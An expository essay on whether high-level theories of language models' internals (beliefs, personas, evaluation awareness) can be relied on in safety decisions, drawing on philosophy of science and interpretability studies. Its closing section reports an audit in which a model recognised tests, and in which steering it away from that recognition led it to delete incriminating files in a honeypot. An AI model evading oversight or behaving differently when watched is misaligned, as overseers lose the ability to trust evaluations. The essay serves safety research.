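# Instrumentalism and realism about high-level theories of AI models' internals in safety decisions

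## High-level theories, mechanisms, and the two attitudes to them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. A training process, not a programmer, sets these values. Researchers who study the networks behind chatbots often describe their internals in words that people normally use for one another, saying that the model believes something, plays a helpful character, or has noticed that the conversation is a test. A high-level theory describes a network's internals in this way, in terms of beliefs, goals, personas or concepts, and leaves out individual values and neurons. A mechanistic account explains how identified parts of the network, and their interactions, produce a behaviour.

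Some high-level theories predict a model's behaviour well even though nobody can describe the underlying mechanism. Instrumentalism is the view that people may rely on such a theory because it predicts and guides action, whether or not the things it posits exist. Realism is the view that people should believe a successful theory is an at least approximately true description of what is in the system. The difference has little practical effect for many purposes, but it matters for safety decisions, meaning choices to release, restrict, monitor, repair or retrain a model because of the harm it might do.

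### What researchers can read and change in a network

A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT or Claude, predicts text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein describe how. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron refines the result. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce a whole sentence, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

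A model's weights are the values that training sets. They stay fixed from one conversation to the next and determine what each layer does to its input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt. A claim about what a model is representing at a given moment is a claim about its activations.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how researchers use probes to look for truth. They feed the network sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", record the activations at one layer, label each record true or false, and train the probe on the labelled records without showing it the sentences. If the probe sorts new records correctly, that layer carries information about truth, or about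 something that correlates with truth in the data. Goldstein and Levinstein recount a well-known case in which Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Their probes recovered whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

A probe can work even if the network doesn't use the information it detects. To test whether the network uses it, researchers make an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internals, and observe the effect. One common tool is the steering vector, a direction that they add to or subtract from the activations to change behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who identified it, carries out one task, such as finding a rhyme for the end of a couplet. Circuits in large models are hard to trace directly, so researchers,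 as Friedman and Duede explain, build a replacement model, in which simpler components imitate the originals with far fewer active units, and trace the circuit there. The result applies to the original model only to the extent that the replacement imitates it accurately.

Single neurons rarely stand for single concepts. Many researchers suspect that networks store concepts in superposition, with each concept represented by a direction that spans many neurons and is nearly at right angles to the others. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network designed to undo this. It learns many directions, usually called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. The features often look meaningful to a human reader, but their number and fineness depend on the experimenter's settings, a problem known as feature splitting. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*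 (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has a principled way to choose among the resulting decompositions.

### Four theories of the same model

At least four high-level theories might describe a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request, and each has its own kind of evidence.

| Theory | Typical evidence | What a mechanistic account would add |
|---|---|---|
| It has a linear direction for refusal | Activations lie further along the direction when the model refuses; adding or removing the direction changes how often it refuses | Which parts write to the direction, what in a request sets them off, how later parts turn it into a refusal, and whether refusals can arise by another route |
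| It believes *p* (here, that the request is dangerous) | A probe finds *p* in the activations; answers and choices fit together as they would if the model believed *p* | Which state carries *p*, and how later computation draws on that state in speech and in action |
| It plays a persona | Tone, professed values and conduct hang together as a sketch of one character predicts | Whether the traits have a common cause or are separate habits that training instilled side by side |
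| It knows that this is a test | Remarks in its reasoning; different conduct in obvious tests and in apparently real use | Which cues produce the recognition, and whether the recognition itself changes the conduct |

Researchers call the recognition in the last row "evaluation awareness". The theories are compatible, since a model might refuse because it recognised a test and do so through the same direction that the refusal theory describes. We cannot tell whether the model would still refuse outside the test if we know only that the refusal theory predicts well.

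The belief theory, as Friedman and Duede present it, uses four conditions from Herrmann and Levinstein. An internal state counts as a belief if states of its kind are mostly true, cohere with one another, occur across subject matters, and help to produce the model's output. The evidence on these conditions is mixed. An early truth classifier, trained on affirmative statements, failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark later found a clearer linear structure for truth in larger models, and Bürger and colleagues argued for two directions, only one of which generalises to new statements and topics. It remains unclear whether models use such states in the way beliefs require. A probe may also have found something other than truth, since a label such as "widely believed by experts" would fit most of the same sentences as "true". And a model might act on a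 statement as a working assumption without believing it. To tell these possibilities apart, Friedman and Duede would change the evidence and the practical stakes and observe whether the model's behaviour shifts. A probe on a fixed set of sentences cannot distinguish them.

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter test of whether an explanation supplies a network's mechanism. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well, meaning that the activations it implies at each layer are close to the ones the model computes, though only for inputs from a specified range. A calculator and a schoolchild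 may agree on every sum and still add by different methods, and only the test of explanatory faithfulness would distinguish them.

Mechanisms also exist at several levels. A biologist can explain an organ by its cells and a cell by its molecules, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to call only the lowest level mechanistic. So a theory stated in terms of concepts can become part of a mechanistic account once somebody has identified the parts that carry the concepts and shown how those parts interact.

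### Reliance without belief

An instrumentalist about evaluation awareness can use a probe to flag doubtful test results, and sees no point in asking whether anything in the model deserves the name "awareness". A realist takes the probe's success as evidence that the model has a state that tracks whether it is being tested and changes its behavior, and so expects to find the same state in situations nobody has checked. The realist can therefore draw more conclusions from the theory, but more of them could be wrong if the theory is false.

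In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen developed a position between these two, which he called constructive empiricism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), he held that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate", which means, roughly, that the theory is right about everything observable. Someone who accepts a theory this way takes its claims about hidden entities literally, as true or false, but stays agnostic about which. A researcher who took this position could use the persona theory of a chatbot, and expect the chatbot's behaviour to keep fitting it, without believing that the network contains a persona.

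Van Fraassen's position is less restrained than it looks, because empirical adequacy covers observable events that no one has yet observed. Anyone who accepts the persona theory on his terms expects it to hold for prompts that no tester has tried, and that expectation is most of what a safety decision needs. Giving up belief in the hidden entity does nothing to justify that expectation.

Pragmatists question a different assumption, that there is one correct description for a theory to match. Williams and colleagues object to searching for a network's single "true" set of features, and propose judging each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. On their view, feature splitting need not be a defect, since a coarse and a fine decomposition may each suit some task. (Interpretability researchers have a related disagreement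 about whether to seek a complete account of a network or settle for tools that work.) But because pragmatists judge usefulness relative to a purpose, they cannot carry trust over from one use to another without fresh evidence. For example, a decomposition that helps to control a model's outputs may be poor at detecting deception.

### The intentional stance and interpretationism

A well-developed argument, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that predictive success is all anyone could ask of a theory of beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies of prediction. The physical stance is to work out what a system will do from its material constitution and the laws of physics. The design stance is to ignore the material and assume that the system will do what it is designed to do. Anybody can predict when an alarm clock will ring, for example,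 without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. This last strategy works on people nearly all the time, and on a chess computer well enough to be the practical choice.

An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett conceded that a lectern behaves exactly like an agent that wants to stay where it is, but he replied that describing it this way yields no new predictions. With people, animals and computers, the stance gives predictive power that is often unavailable by any other practical method.

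Dennett's view of what this power shows changed over time. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to an observer and the strategy that observer uses to explain and predict its behaviour. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a passage in which he leaves aside whether the object "really" has beliefs, which is effectively instrumentalism. By 1981 he was defending a mild realism. He argued that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact, and that to be a believer just is to be reliably predictable by means of it. He later developed this realism under the heading of "real patterns".

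Dennett also distinguished knowing how to use a predictive method from knowing why it works. If astrology really did predict people's lives, astrologers could teach the method and still have no idea why it worked. He did think that success in predicting a versatile system severely limits what its internal constitution could be, because a device that responds sensibly to many kinds of evidence in many situations needs a rich inner structure. That is a reason to expect some mechanism, but it does not identify which one. The stances also have limits that matter for safety. An alarm clock's design no longer predicts its behavior if the clock is filled with liquid helium. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, the intentional stance does not yield a stable interpretation, and Dennett accepted that there may then be no fact about what exactly they believe.

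Goldstein and Lederman have recently stated the general view, interpretationism, for artificial systems. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote their thesis that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The thesis does not require internal states of a particular kind. Representationalists, in the tradition of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, instead hold that a belief that *p* requires an internal state that represents *p* and plays the right causal role.

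Without endorsing the thesis, Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure the predictability that it refers to. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, forecasting the results of social science experiments) and put 16 different questions to the models about each case. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The hypothesis was that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision it takes the form

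logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where *a* is the answer, logit(*x*) is the log-odds log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and α and β are constants that Smolin and Wilder fitted separately to each decision. The formula makes belief push a given decision steadily in one direction. For highly capable models, the *z* inferred from one group of answers predicted the others with a concordance index between roughly 0.8 and 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the predictions rank all cases correctly. Weaker models did much worse. The simplicity of the formula does important work here. If the link between *z* and the answers were flexible enough, one number could encode any behaviour at all, and the lectern would be back.

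If interpretationism is right, the two attitudes no longer differ over beliefs and desires, because predicting well enough is what makes a theory of them true. This doesn't settle the safety question, because interpretationism concerns all of the system's actions and a tester has seen only some of them. An interpretationist who has watched a model behave honestly in ten thousand tests still has to infer that it will behave honestly elsewhere before they can securely attribute honest aims to it.

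It can also be unclear which system the beliefs belong to. Language models can change their behaviour when the wording changes slightly, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to crediting them with beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent. Another is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied outputs. Smolin and Wilder add that the beliefs could belong to a persona. They also found that a model's inferred beliefs shift meaningfully as it reasons through a problem, so a running instance can differ from the model it started as. A test result may therefore describe an instance that no longer exists when the model goes into use.

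### Observable numbers, doubtful descriptions

Van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable applies oddly to neural networks. People doubt electrons partly because they are too small to see, but anyone who holds a network's weights can read each one exactly, compute every activation for a given input, repeat an experiment perfectly, and change any number at will. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this access to that of a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. They add that researchers must still posit features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles, because the computation generally doesn't make sense in terms of neurons and weights.

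The doubt thus concerns how researchers describe the data. A direction in a network's activations is a list of numbers, and nobody disputes that it exists once someone has written it down, but the claim that it is a direction *for refusal*, or that a certain pattern *is about* being in a test, may be false. For example, Friedman and Duede report that probes of the Othello network gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white". The activations had not changed, so an investigator who tried only one set of labels could have misjudged what the network represents, even with access to all the activations.

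Exact readings also cover only one input at a time. Researchers can't run a model on every possible prompt, so even with complete access to the numbers, they may not know what the model will do next week. Philosophers disagree about how much this access helps. Goldstein and Levinstein expect "perfect internal access" to make the representationalist's question easier to answer as understanding improves. Friedman and Duede suspect that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying some mental states, including desires, and would look first at behaviour across many environments.

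### Release, monitoring and repair

The dispute matters in practice for oversight, the checks by which people find out what a model does and correct it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which the human overseer of a high-risk system should understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and be able to intervene. They argue that this requires knowing how the trained system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed the error in advance. Once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, the error was easy to explain and predict.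 The case shows that knowledge of a model's internals can expose a fault that testing misses, but safety decisions differ in what they require, and the case does not show that all of them need such knowledge.

When developers decide whether to release a model, or to restrict one that is already available, they use a theory to predict what the model will do. They have test results from some situations and need to predict its behavior in others, including some that users will invent later. There are usually too many possible inputs to test them all. A theory such as "it has no wish to deceive its users" can support release only if it holds in the situations that nobody has tried.

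Monitoring requires less in one respect, because an operator who uses a probe to watch a running model needs the probe's signal to correlate with the harm and doesn't need to know why it does. But the correlation has to hold as users, tasks and the model itself change, and the operator may never learn of the harms the probe missed.

Someone who tries to fix bad behaviour by retraining a model, or by subtracting a direction from its activations, assumes that what they are changing caused the behaviour and that the change won't make other behaviour worse. A thermometer predicts fever very well, but cooling the thermometer doesn't treat the fever. Similarly, a high-level theory can predict a model's behaviour very well and still be a poor guide to fixing it, because the theory may not identify the cause.

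A theory's record of success without a mechanism may therefore justify relying on it for one of these decisions but not another, so each decision has to be considered separately.

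## What predictive success shows about a theory

The instrumentalist's argument for relying on a high-level theory makes no claim about what is inside the network. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The theory predicted the model's behaviour well on the cases that researchers tried.
2. The safety decision concerns cases like those.
3. A theory that has predicted well on some cases will probably predict well on others like them.
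4. So the theory will probably predict well on the cases that the decision concerns, and the people who make the decision may rely on it.

Anyone can check step 1 against the record. Step 3 is ordinary induction, which realists also need. The main problem is the word "like" in step 2. Any two prompts are alike in countless ways, and only some of them affect what the model does. Philosophers call a category projectible when its observed members are good evidence about its unobserved ones. "Medical questions" might be a projectible category for a theory of what a model believes but not for a theory of when it refuses. We can't tell from a high score on the tested questions whether the category is projectible for a given theory.

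### Four grades of success

A theory deserves more credit for a success that it could easily have missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that, in older philosophical usage, a prediction is a consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation is a consequence that somebody had already verified. Predictivists hold that the same evidence confirms a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it.

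Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this distinction to interpretability. They liken fit to known data to a network's score on its training examples, and novel success to its score on a test set. The test set may resemble the training data, or it may differ in kind, as when scientists look for observations that could refute their theory. A further distinction is between observing and intervening. The University of Pennsylvania's *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* summarises a scheme by Hofman and colleagues that sorts research by this distinction and by whether it explains or predicts. Together these distinctions suggest four grades of success for a theory of a network.

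| Grade | What researchers do | How a false theory could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting known data | Adjust the theory until it matches behaviour they have already recorded | It has enough adjustable parts |
| Predicting held-out cases | Fix the theory, then test it on cases of the same kind that they kept aside | It uses a correlation that holds throughout the data set |
| Predicting new kinds of case | Test it on a subject, wording or task that played no part in building it | The correlation happens to hold there too |
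| Predicting the result of an intervention | Change the network's internals and compare the outcome with the theory's prediction | The change produces the expected behaviour by another route |

Within any grade, a theory is riskier if it rules out more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this virtue precision: a precise theory concentrates its predictions on a small part of what could happen. The theory that a chatbot is playing a complicated character, for example, may fit refusal and compliance equally well, so neither outcome supports it much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary. Let Acc(*E*) be the probability that an explanation *E* gives to the data, and *k*(*E*) a measure of its complexity. The explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), so any small edit that improved log Acc(*E*) would raise *k*(*E*) by at least as much.

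### One number for sixteen answers

The study by Smolin and Wilder reaches the third grade. They modeled a yes-or-no decision as logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), where *z* is the hidden degree of belief, and required β to be positive. When a prompt asked for a numerical probability, they assumed that the model's reports scatter around *z*. This fixes the scale, so that a *z* of 0.7 means "70% likely" and not just "more likely than a *z* of 0.6". They also assumed that the answers are independent of one another given *z*, so any correlation between them must come from *z*.

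Without such restrictions the exercise would be worthless, because a single number could reproduce any set of answers. Any thirteen yes-or-no answers can be written as ones and zeros after a binary point, which gives a number *z* between 0 and 1. If the rule for the fifth decision could be "read the fifth digit of *z*", and likewise for the others, that number would reproduce all thirteen answers, however incoherent they were. Requiring β to be positive excludes this trick, because a rising *z* must then make each action more likely, whereas the fifth digit flips back and forth as *z* rises. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns. If each decision simply switched from no to yes at a fixed value of *z*, at most 14 of those patterns could occur. The actual formula allows for noise, so every pattern remains possible, but most are improbable.

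For each case in the three domains (kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments), three of the 16 prompts asked for a probability, such as how likely the patient was to be ill, and thirteen asked for a decision. One of the thirteen asked a plain question, such as whether to recommend screening. The other twelve used three framings that are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. A prompt might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, say that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, or offer a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. A ratio of *r* to 1 implies a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1), and the prompts used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19.

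Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the highly capable models, concordance was high and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, which shows that the method doesn't find a coherent belief in every model. Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions of the theory, one that allowed the relation between *z* and the answers to be curved and one that added a second hidden number. Neither predicted noticeably better, so the theory was hard to vary in at least those two ways.

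All this is success on held-out cases. To predict new kinds of case, they wrote the threshold τ that each prompt implies into the formula:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

Here α and β are the same for every framing. Suppose α is 0 and β is 2, and the model faces the four-to-one bet, for which τ is 0.2. We can then use the formula, without observing the model bet, to calculate that it has a 94% chance of accepting if its degree of belief is 0.5 and about a 16% chance if its degree of belief is 0.1.

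Smolin and Wilder fitted this version to two framings and predicted the third, did the same with domains, and then tested it on a new framing and a new domain at once. For the most capable models, the predictions were accurate in all three tests, with concordance close to 1 and roughly 60 to 80% of the variance explained. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than predictions fitted to the setting being tested. The predictions also explained somewhat less of the variance in one case, Werewolf decisions, when the researchers inferred *z* from the probability reports alone and fitted on the other two domains.

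An evaluator could reasonably use these results to predict how a capable model will decide another yes-or-no question about an uncertain fact. The evaluator might need to ask for only a single probability, since for the best models that answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance (measured above chance) that all the other answers gave together. Weaker models need more care, partly because the framing affects them. They often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet.

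The results don't show much more than that. Every question concerned a fact with two possible values and required a single decision from the model. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that this is a very limited part of what people use language models for. They measured nothing inside the networks, and changing the threshold in a prompt changes the input, so even the successful transfer doesn't test the fourth grade. They also kept only the cases in which they could parse a model's answers to all 16 prompts, which were 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts didn't reward a model for hiding its estimate, although definitions of deception, which presuppose beliefs, matter most when a model has something to hide.

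In a follow-up experiment that bears directly on step 2, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for several probability estimates after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which stretch came before them. Answers from one stretch still helped to predict decisions made after another, but generally less well than answers from the same stretch. So even two runs of the same model on the same patient may not be similar enough for a precise prediction.

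### The no-miracles argument

A realist would say that this much success needs an explanation, and that the best one is that the theory is at least roughly true. The argument gets its name from Hilary Putnam's 1975 remark that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan 1981), which attacks the argument, sets out its structure. If theories are approximately true, they will typically succeed, and if their central terms refer to real things, they will generally succeed. Theories do succeed, so they are probably approximately true and their central terms probably refer.

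Smolin and Wilder's results illustrate the argument. Suppose a capable model has a degree of belief about whether the patient is ill and uses it whenever the question comes up. Then one number should predict its answers to all sixteen prompts, including those in a framing that the researchers held back. One number does predict them, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the answers had no common source.

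Constructive empiricists, who accept theories without believing the theories' claims about hidden entities, resist the last step. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* gives their reason: although a true theory will get the observable facts right, a theory can get them right without being true. Van Fraassen's own explanation for the success of science is that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is unsurprising that the surviving ones have succeeded.

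Selection of this kind certainly happens in interpretability. A researcher who trains fifty probes and publishes the best one will publish a probe with a good score, whatever it detects. Selection explains why we have successful theories, but it doesn't explain why a particular theory works or give any reason to think it will keep working. It also can't easily explain success on data that played no part in the selection. The realist therefore seems right that the answers in the held-back framing need some common explanation.

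The argument fails because a standing belief is not the only possible explanation of the predictive success. Each of Smolin and Wilder's prompts presents the facts of the case and tells the model to reason before it answers. A capable model could work out an estimate in writing each time and then apply whatever rule the prompt gives. Its estimates would mostly agree, because the same model would be working through the same facts, and one number would predict the answers just as well. Yet the model would carry no belief about the patient from one prompt to the next. An interpretationist may reply that this is one way of having a belief. The difference still matters to anyone who hopes to read the belief off the activations or change it, because if the model works out its estimate each time, there may be nothing to find until it has started to reason.

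The point can be put in terms of probability. Let *T* be the realist's theory, *R* a rival and *S* the observed success. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(*T* | *S*) / Pr(*R* | *S*) = [Pr(*T*) / Pr(*R*)] × [Pr(*S* | *T*) / Pr(*S* | *R*)]

A successful risky prediction raises the odds of *T* relative to rivals that made the success unlikely, such as the theory that a model's answers have no common basis. If a rival predicted the same success, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

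Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a similar argument about scientists who train a network to predict a natural phenomenon and then explain the network in order to learn about the phenomenon. Suppose two networks both predict the phenomenon perfectly, but only one has an internal structure that matches the phenomenon's own. Any check that only compares predictions with outcomes gives both the same score. Oh and Jin conclude that reliable prediction justifies using a network to predict, but doesn't by itself justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. The same reasoning applies when the phenomenon is a language model and the predictions come from a theory of beliefs. Instrumentalists can accept this conclusion, because they claim only that reliable prediction justifies using the theory to predict.

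### The pessimistic induction

Laudan's objection to the no-miracles argument comes from the history of science. In the nineteenth century, physicists explained light as a wave in the ether, a medium that was supposed to fill space. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory implied, surprisingly, that a bright spot should appear in the centre of the shadow of a circular disc, and experimenters found it. This was a new kind of case by any reasonable standard, and the theory predicted it correctly even though there is no ether. Laudan adds the phlogiston theory of combustion, the caloric theory of heat, the humoral theory of medicine and several others, which all had successes and posited things that don't exist. The pessimistic induction is the inference from examples like these that today's successful theories are probably false as well.

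His history also shows that a theory can refer to real things and still predict poorly. Atoms exist and continents move, yet the atomic theory of eighteenth-century chemists performed so badly that most of them abandoned it, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for some thirty years. Smolin and Wilder allow for something like this in weaker models, whose answers vary with a common number even where they match neither the stated probabilities nor the instructions. A low score for the belief theory therefore doesn't establish that a model has no beliefs.

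The induction is statistically weak. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose entities are real, there are half a dozen successful theories whose entities are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions where this ratio comes from and how theories should be counted. Laudan also chose his examples to suit his argument. When Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a list of 124, he found that 72% were still accepted, 15% had been abandoned and 12% were under debate. That doesn't settle much either, because the dispute is about whether accepted theories are true.

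A further objection, due to Peter Lewis, is that the induction ignores how rare true theories may have been. In the encyclopedia's example, every true theory succeeds, 5% of false theories succeed, and one theory in 50 is true. Among successful theories, the share that are true is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

In this example, most successful theories are false, even though success is a good test of truth. If half of all theories were true, about 95% of the successful ones would be true. So a long list of successful but false theories may only show that true theories used to be rare.

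The same gap in our knowledge is a problem for the realist. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, cites Magnus and Callender's point that nobody knows how often scientists propose true theories, and without that figure we can't infer from a theory's success how probable it is. The problem is worse for theories of neural networks, because we also rarely know how often a false theory would have passed the same test. The field is too young for a serious induction over its history, though it already has some reversals, such as the early truth classifier that failed on negated sentences. Mechanistic accounts are also vulnerable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both looked valid.

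Many realists now defend only the parts of a theory that produced its success. Peter Vickers offers a test for identifying those parts. If a claim helps to derive a prediction only because it implies a weaker claim that would have been enough, the success gives no reason to believe the stronger claim. Fresnel's equations for reflected light carried over into James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, but physicists later abandoned the ether. A structural realist would say that the equations were the part worth believing.

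Vickers's test, applied to the sixteen prompts, shows which claims the predictions required. Smolin and Wilder could predict the held-out answers within one domain by assuming only that a model's answers rise and fall together along a single scale. Predicting a new framing also required the claim that the scale works as a probability and that the model acts roughly when this probability passes the threshold in the prompt. For capable models, this stronger claim contributed to the predictions' success. No prediction required the claim that the scale corresponds to a state in the network, that the state persists between conversations, or that it is the sort of thing people have when they believe something, so a selective realist should leave those claims open.

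The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that people identify the working parts of an old theory in hindsight. They credit its success to whichever parts have survived, then treat it as a discovery that those parts are true. Stathis Psillos replies that one can often identify what produced a theory's success without knowing what replaced it, as Einstein could with Newton's law of attraction. Researchers who study networks have an advantage because they can remove an assumption from their theory and rerun the test. Smolin and Wilder could do this in an afternoon of computing, whereas a historian has to reconstruct what Fresnel's derivation depended on. But they can only learn which assumptions were needed for the cases they ran.

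### Why expect success to continue?

An instrumentalist can accept all of Laudan's history, because instrumentalists want only predictions from a theory, and Fresnel's equations still describe reflected light with or without an ether. But scientists also abandon theories because their predictions fail. Newton's theory of gravity accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit and left a remainder that Einstein later explained. The theory's many successes elsewhere did not show that it would fall short for Mercury. A more modest pessimistic induction therefore applies to the instrumentalist too. Very successful theories have often failed at the edge of the range in which people had tested them, and safety decisions often concern cases at or beyond that edge.

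The theory that a chatbot is honest and the theory that it is honest only when it recognises a test have the same predictive record if the chatbot recognised every test it was given. But they predict different behaviour after release, and so support different decisions. An instrumentalist who relies on the first theory because it has predicted well has just as much reason to rely on the second, and needs something besides the record to choose between them.

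More testing of the same sort won't distinguish between explanations that predict the same results. Oh and Jin discuss networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images partly by using the markers that label the sides of the body, which helped because the images of infected and healthy patients had come from different sources. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. Oh and Jin point out that extra data exposes only the shortcuts that fail in it. If a shortcut works in every population that researchers can collect, they have to create a case where it would fail, for instance by altering an image to show disease in a patient positioned as healthy patients usually are. They can do this only if somebody already suspects what the shortcut is.

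Random sampling can justify expecting a model's success to continue, without any view about the network's internals. Suppose testers draw *n* conversations at random from those the model will actually face, and it behaves well in all of them. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean conversations therefore make a failure rate above 0.03% implausible. This inference no longer holds if users change what they ask, the developer updates the model, or the model can distinguish the tests from ordinary use. Even a 0.03% failure rate would mean 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily, which is tolerable if the failures are bad jokes but not if they are help with weapons.

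An instrumentalist might appeal instead to a theory's record of surviving changes. The belief theory carried over from medicine and Werewolf to social science, so perhaps it will carry over to the next subject. This is a better argument than a high score in one domain, but it generalizes from the kinds of change already tested to new ones, and three domains and three framings are a small sample. In all of them, a model also reads some evidence and makes a choice, so they give little guidance about an agent that works for hours, meets people who want to mislead it, and has to decide for itself which questions to ask.

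The remaining option is to find out why the theory has worked and check whether the same cause will operate in the new cases. Researchers don't have to believe in everything the theory posits to do this, and a partial answer may be enough. If they knew that a capable model's decisions agree because it writes down an estimate and then follows the instruction, they would expect less agreement when it has to answer without writing one, and they could test that before anyone relied on the agreement. A realist who says the model has a belief has proposed a cause, but still needs evidence that the belief will govern the model's behavior in the situations the safety decision concerns.

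## Safety work that uses theories without a mechanism

In 2025 Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved well in tests designed to tempt it to misbehave. Anthropic had to decide whether the model would behave well anywhere or had recognised the tests, since both theories fit the results equally well. Researchers gathered evidence on the question by changing the model's internals, although they couldn't explain how the model recognised a test or how the recognition affected its behaviour.

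### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report on the model, describes the audit, which included a set of 100 "honeypots". These are invented situations in which the model works as an agent, usually with access to emails and files, and has an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, it learns that a compliance scan will expose its misconduct and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window, when nobody is logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on the 100 prompts, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took them on about 11%.

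However, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked on more than 80% of the honeypots that it seemed to be in a test, and such remarks had become more common over training. To look for a matching change inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version from partway through training. They then ran an early version and the final one on the same prompts and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their activity had risen. The ten features that had risen most included several for fake or fictional content. For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features' activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the rise.

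They then tried to suppress the recognition. They collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one pair, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of a sentence that described the assistant as undergoing testing, and at the end of one that described it as having a conversation with a user. The direction is the difference between the two:

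*v* = *a*(testing) − *a*(conversation)

To steer the model away from the idea of a test, they replaced the activation *h* at every token with

*h*′ = *h* − *c* · *v*

where *c* sets the strength. A small *c* has no effect and a large one makes the model write nonsense, so the researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error and discarded garbled responses.

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and some also made it misbehave. Most produced misaligned actions on none of the prompts or on 1 to 5% of them, and the highest rate was 8 or 9%. In the compliance scan, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the testing direction, the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files. So recognizing a test may affect what the model does even when it doesn't mention the test.

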